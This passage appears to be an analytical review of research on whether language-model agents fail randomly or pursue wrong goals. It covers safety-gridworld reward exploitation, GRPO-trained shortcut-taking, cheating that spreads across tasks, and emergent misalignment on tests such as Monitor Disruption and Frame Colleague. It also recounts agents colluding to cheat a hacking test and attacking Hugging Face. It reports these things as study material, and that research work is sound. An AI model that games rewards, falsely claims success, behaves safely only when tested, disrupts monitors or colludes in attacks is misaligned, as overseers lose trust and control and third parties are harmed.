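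*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the comparison of long and short attempts. A long argument may make more of the options look plausible than a short one. If so, longer attempts would produce more varied answers because of the questions, whichever model answered them. One of Hägele and colleagues' results fits this suggestion. On GPQA, error-incoherence rose with length in almost the same way in Qwen3 models of every size, although the larger ones were more accurate.

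Making more mistakes doesn't automatically mean that variance makes up a larger share of the error. For a single unit test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, so it falls as the test gets harder. This is a counterexample to another commenter's claim that inconsistency trivially rises on harder tasks because models make more mistakes on them.

The main limitation is the choice of tasks. Hägele and colleagues say their tests involved no meaningful reward misspecification, and they worry that when training does reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias would come to dominate the error. Their results are good evidence that 2025 models often failed inconsistently on long tasks with clear right answers. To learn what happens when a faulty reward favours a particular failure, researchers need environments with such a reward.

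### Language models in the safety gridworlds

Leike and colleagues created the AI Safety Gridworlds in 2017 for small reinforcement-learning agents. Çağatan and Zhao turned them into text so that language models could play them. In five of the nine environments, the agent's observed reward differs from a hidden reward that measures what the designers want. The prompt showed the grid as text symbols and listed the available actions, but didn't explain the objective, the rewards or what counted as safe.

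They tested four models without any extra training, for 100 episodes of up to 50 steps in each environment. These are the average results for two of them:

| Environment and what the designers want | GPT-5-mini: observed / hidden | Qwen3-235B-Thinking: observed / hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor: avoid a forbidden shortcut even when no supervisor is there to punish it | 28.1 / 13.4 | 25.8 / 12.3 |
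| Tomato Watering: water the plants, not just make them look watered | 13.3 / 3.4 | 7.8 / 3.8 |
| Sokoban: avoid irreversible side effects while pushing a box | 41.2 / 34.8 | 32.3 / 22.8 |
| Boat Race: complete laps of a track | 9.4 / 12.7 | 24.1 / 48.4 |
| Safe Interruptibility: don't avoid or disable an off-switch | −33.4 / −17.8 | −1.6 / 41.3 |

Çağatan and Zhao describe several of these results as reward exploitation, but the evidence is uneven. In Absent Supervisor, the models took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was present, so they may have been taking the shortest route without inferring that they would go unpunished.

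In Boat Race, the agent earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. GPT-5-mini eventually started stepping onto one arrow and back again, and it continued after noting in its reasoning that it was going back and forth. Qwen3-235B-Thinking worked out from the map that it should complete laps. Qwen3-235B-Instruct, a version of the model that doesn't reason at length before acting, had a hidden reward of −9.1, which rose to 22.0 when the researchers told it to complete laps. Some of its failure therefore came from not knowing the task, but even with the instruction it scored lower than the Thinking model did without it.

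Behaviour that looks safe could also come from a misunderstanding. In Safe Interruptibility, Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned a high hidden reward because it walked onto the tile that could shut it down. It had misread the tile's letter "I" as an item to collect, and when the tile disappeared, it treated the item as picked up. The same model might avoid the tile if the designers drew it differently.

The Distributional Shift environment changes the layout of a lava field. All four models scored badly, from −54.7 to −6.5 when about 40 was possible. GPT-5-mini reached the goal in one episode but walked into the lava in another, after wrongly reasoning that it was lined up with a gap. This is the kind of inconsistent failure that Hägele and colleagues describe, and it doesn't suggest that the model had the wrong goal.

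### What reinforcement learning added

To see how reward changes this behaviour, Çağatan and Zhao trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters in four of the environments. They used GRPO, which, unlike PPO, has no critic. The model makes several attempts from the same starting point, four in this study, and GRPO calculates each attempt's advantage by comparing its return with the group's average. If three attempts earn 20 and one earns 30, the update makes the actions in the higher-earning attempt more likely. If all four take the same route, their returns are equal and every advantage is zero.

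Before training, the models scored close to the minimum and showed no such gap between observed and hidden reward. Training in Absent Supervisor produced one. In the two smaller models, observed reward rose sharply while hidden reward stayed near 0. Two of the three runs with the 7-billion-parameter model reached about 25 observed and 10 hidden, and the 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 and 25 before the researchers stopped training. They say the gap narrowed at the largest size, but these rounded figures put it at about 15 at both sizes. Larger models therefore behaved more safely in absolute terms but still learned to take the shortcut.

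Çağatan and Zhao blame a lack of exploration. The models were competent enough to find the shortcut immediately, so they never discovered the safe route. They still took the shortcut when the researchers gave them a longer history, prompted them to explore or judged their individual steps during training. A small bonus for random choices had no effect, and a large one made the models' output incoherent.

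In Absent Supervisor, though, exploration alone is unlikely to solve the problem. When the supervisor is away, the shortcut earns more observed reward than the safe route, so an agent that tried both would still learn to take the shortcut. This is reward misspecification, so designers would have to change the reward to fix it.

Boat Race is more like the corridor with the coin. The trained models with 7 and 14 billion parameters stepped back and forth on one arrow, which earned an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had completed laps for an observed reward of only 24. Because the observed reward hardly distinguished the two strategies, the models settled on the one they found first.

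Training produced different results in environments where the observed reward matched what the designers wanted. Models of every size learned Distributional Shift well. In Island Navigation, they had to reach a goal without stepping into water, which ended the episode. The smaller models mistook the water for the goal. Each step lost a point, so walking straight into the water scored better than wandering, and training reinforced the mistake. In one run, the largest model learned to reach the real goal.

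The mistake in Island Navigation and the loop in Boat Race are both systematic failures, but they have different causes. The models that walked into water were wrong about the map, and training then rewarded them for acting on that error. The looping models had learned to earn reward without completing laps.

### Whether reward exploitation spreads to other tasks

If a model learned only that stepping back and forth earns reward in Boat Race, the harm would be limited to that environment. Several studies have tested whether models learn something more general. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models that learned to cheat on one kind of task also cheated on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems. They cheated on harder problems from LeetCode too, but less often. During the original training, cheating began when true performance stopped improving or started to fall.

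IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes a study, carried out with the University of Notre Dame and presented in 2026, that trained language models in four environments with loopholes. In one, models graded their own answers, the researchers audited only some of the grades, and the models learned to claim success whether or not they were right. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of claims are audited, and that a claim to be correct scores 1 unless an audit finds it false, in which case it scores −5. A false claim then scores 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 on average, so if admitting a wrong answer scores 0, a model scores higher by lying.

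In the other environments, models edited the field holding their score, wrote summaries that shared words with a reference text but were less useful, and behaved safely only when a prompt's style suggested a test. Models that had learned one exploit could often apply or discover another, and models trained on their output also cheated more. IBM Research's account gives no rates, so it doesn't show how strong these effects were. It presents them as failures that can occur even when the reward is correct, but rewarding false claims or shared words is reward misspecification as this report uses the term. Behaving safely only in response to a prompt's style is closer to a shortcut, and a model that did this would look inconsistent to anyone who pooled results from formal and informal prompts.

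The most serious claim is that learning to cheat on programming tasks makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported this in 2025 for models trained in the company's own environments. Outsiders don't have those environments or the models' parameters, so Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026).

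They trained models on programming problems that could be passed with any of three cheats. In one version, the prompt described the cheats and told the model not to use them. In another, the researchers first trained the model on about 70,000 invented articles, blog posts and papers that described the cheats, and left them out of the prompt. They then tested the models on situations that had nothing to do with the programming problems. The table shows how often some of the models that had learned to cheat gave misaligned responses, overall and on two of the tests:

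| Model and how it learned of the cheats | Overall | Monitor Disruption | Frame Colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, prompt | 4.0% | 1% | 18% |
| Olmo 32B, prompt | 6.4% | 7% | 27% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, prompt | 4.1% | 18% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, documents (two runs) | 12.8%, 10.0% | 4%, 10% | 65%, 39% |
| Olmo 32B, documents (two runs) | 6.3%, 5.7% | 9%, 15% | 25%, 15% |

The raw rates overstate the effect of cheating. Golechha and colleagues also trained models in the same way with the cheats disabled. Compared with these models, Olmo 32B was significantly more misaligned overall in the version with documents. The evidence for Olmo 7B was less clear because it had become slightly more misaligned even without the cheats. The documents alone made Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B more misaligned before any reinforcement learning, which MacDiarmid and colleagues hadn't found in their model.

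The GPT-OSS models didn't learn to cheat from documents alone. When Golechha and colleagues accidentally combined the documents with the prompts, every model learned to cheat, but GPT-OSS 120B became significantly less misaligned. The researchers conclude that cheating occurred consistently in their experiments but spread inconsistently.

These results are uneven, so a single new goal is an unlikely explanation. Olmo 7B misbehaved mostly in one test and GPT-OSS 20B mostly in another. The models may have acquired several tendencies, each appearing in certain situations. Error-incoherence would be misleading here too, because a model can look more random merely by misbehaving less often. If the chance of misbehaviour were the same every time Frame Colleague was run, the two Olmo runs with misbehaviour rates of 65% and 15% would have error-incoherences of 35% and 85%.

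### A failure outside the laboratory

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat, and hundreds of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research sent three investigators to OpenAI, and their report is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says that the most common reason agents gave for joining the attack was to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could trick it. They wrongly believed that it would reject answers they had clearly got by cheating. The agents seem to have persistently pursued a passing score while acting on a false belief, and random errors would not explain days of coordinated work. But an agent's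 written reasoning does not prove its motives. In the forum discussion of *Brief independent investigation*, one of the investigators notes that root causes were outside its scope, and a commenter quotes the report as saying that the investigators couldn't query the main model. The evidence also does not establish that distribution shift was responsible. According to OpenAI, agents had been using such message boards in training since May. If training had rewarded similar cheating, that could explain the behaviour without any shift.

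### Which findings from small agents carry over

The finding that carries over best to language models is that agents exploit faulty rewards. Pan and colleagues found this in small networks, and language models do it in Absent Supervisor. Ambiguous rewards also remain a problem for language models, as the loops in Boat Race show.

Earlier training affects language models as well as maze agents, since documents about cheating were enough for the Olmo models to learn to cheat later. But Brown and Young could predict a maze agent's preferences because they knew the colour and shape of every target it had trained on. Nobody has a comparable list for a language model, and the same documents had different effects on Olmo and GPT-OSS.

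The account of how habits form needs to change for language-model agents. Suau and colleagues' agents had explored the T-Maze before they settled into a habit, so keeping old experience could help them. A competent language model may take an obvious route from the first episode, and would then have no broader experience to keep.

Language models also have an advantage over the small agents because designers can tell them what to do. An instruction improved Qwen3-235B-Instruct's performance in Boat Race without any training, whereas the CoinRun agent could not receive one. Failure on a new task is therefore not always a sign of a fixed goal.

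The small agents' behavior also doesn't show how ambitious a language model's goals will be. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete hard tasks or to appear to have completed them. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. This suggests that the wrong goals seen so far are mostly tied to the task at hand, although the finding predates the attack on Hugging Face.

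A better test of whether failures are systematic would combine the methods used on small agents with repeated sampling. Researchers could train a language model to repair software in projects where the faulty file is always the most recently edited one. They would reward the model only for fixing the fault, so the reward would be correct. They would then test it on projects where the fault is in an older file, running each test many times with different wordings and recording which file the model changed whenever it failed. They would train a control model on projects where the fault could be in any file.

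If the failures were random, they would be spread over many files, and over more files as the tasks got longer. If the model had learned a proxy, most failures would involve the newest file, and more often than in the control model. The researchers could then edit a different file halfway through a run so that it became the newest. A model using the proxy should switch to that file, while one that had misread the code should stay with the file it had chosen. Because the test counts only failures, a model that used the proxy on one attempt in ten would still show a clear pattern.
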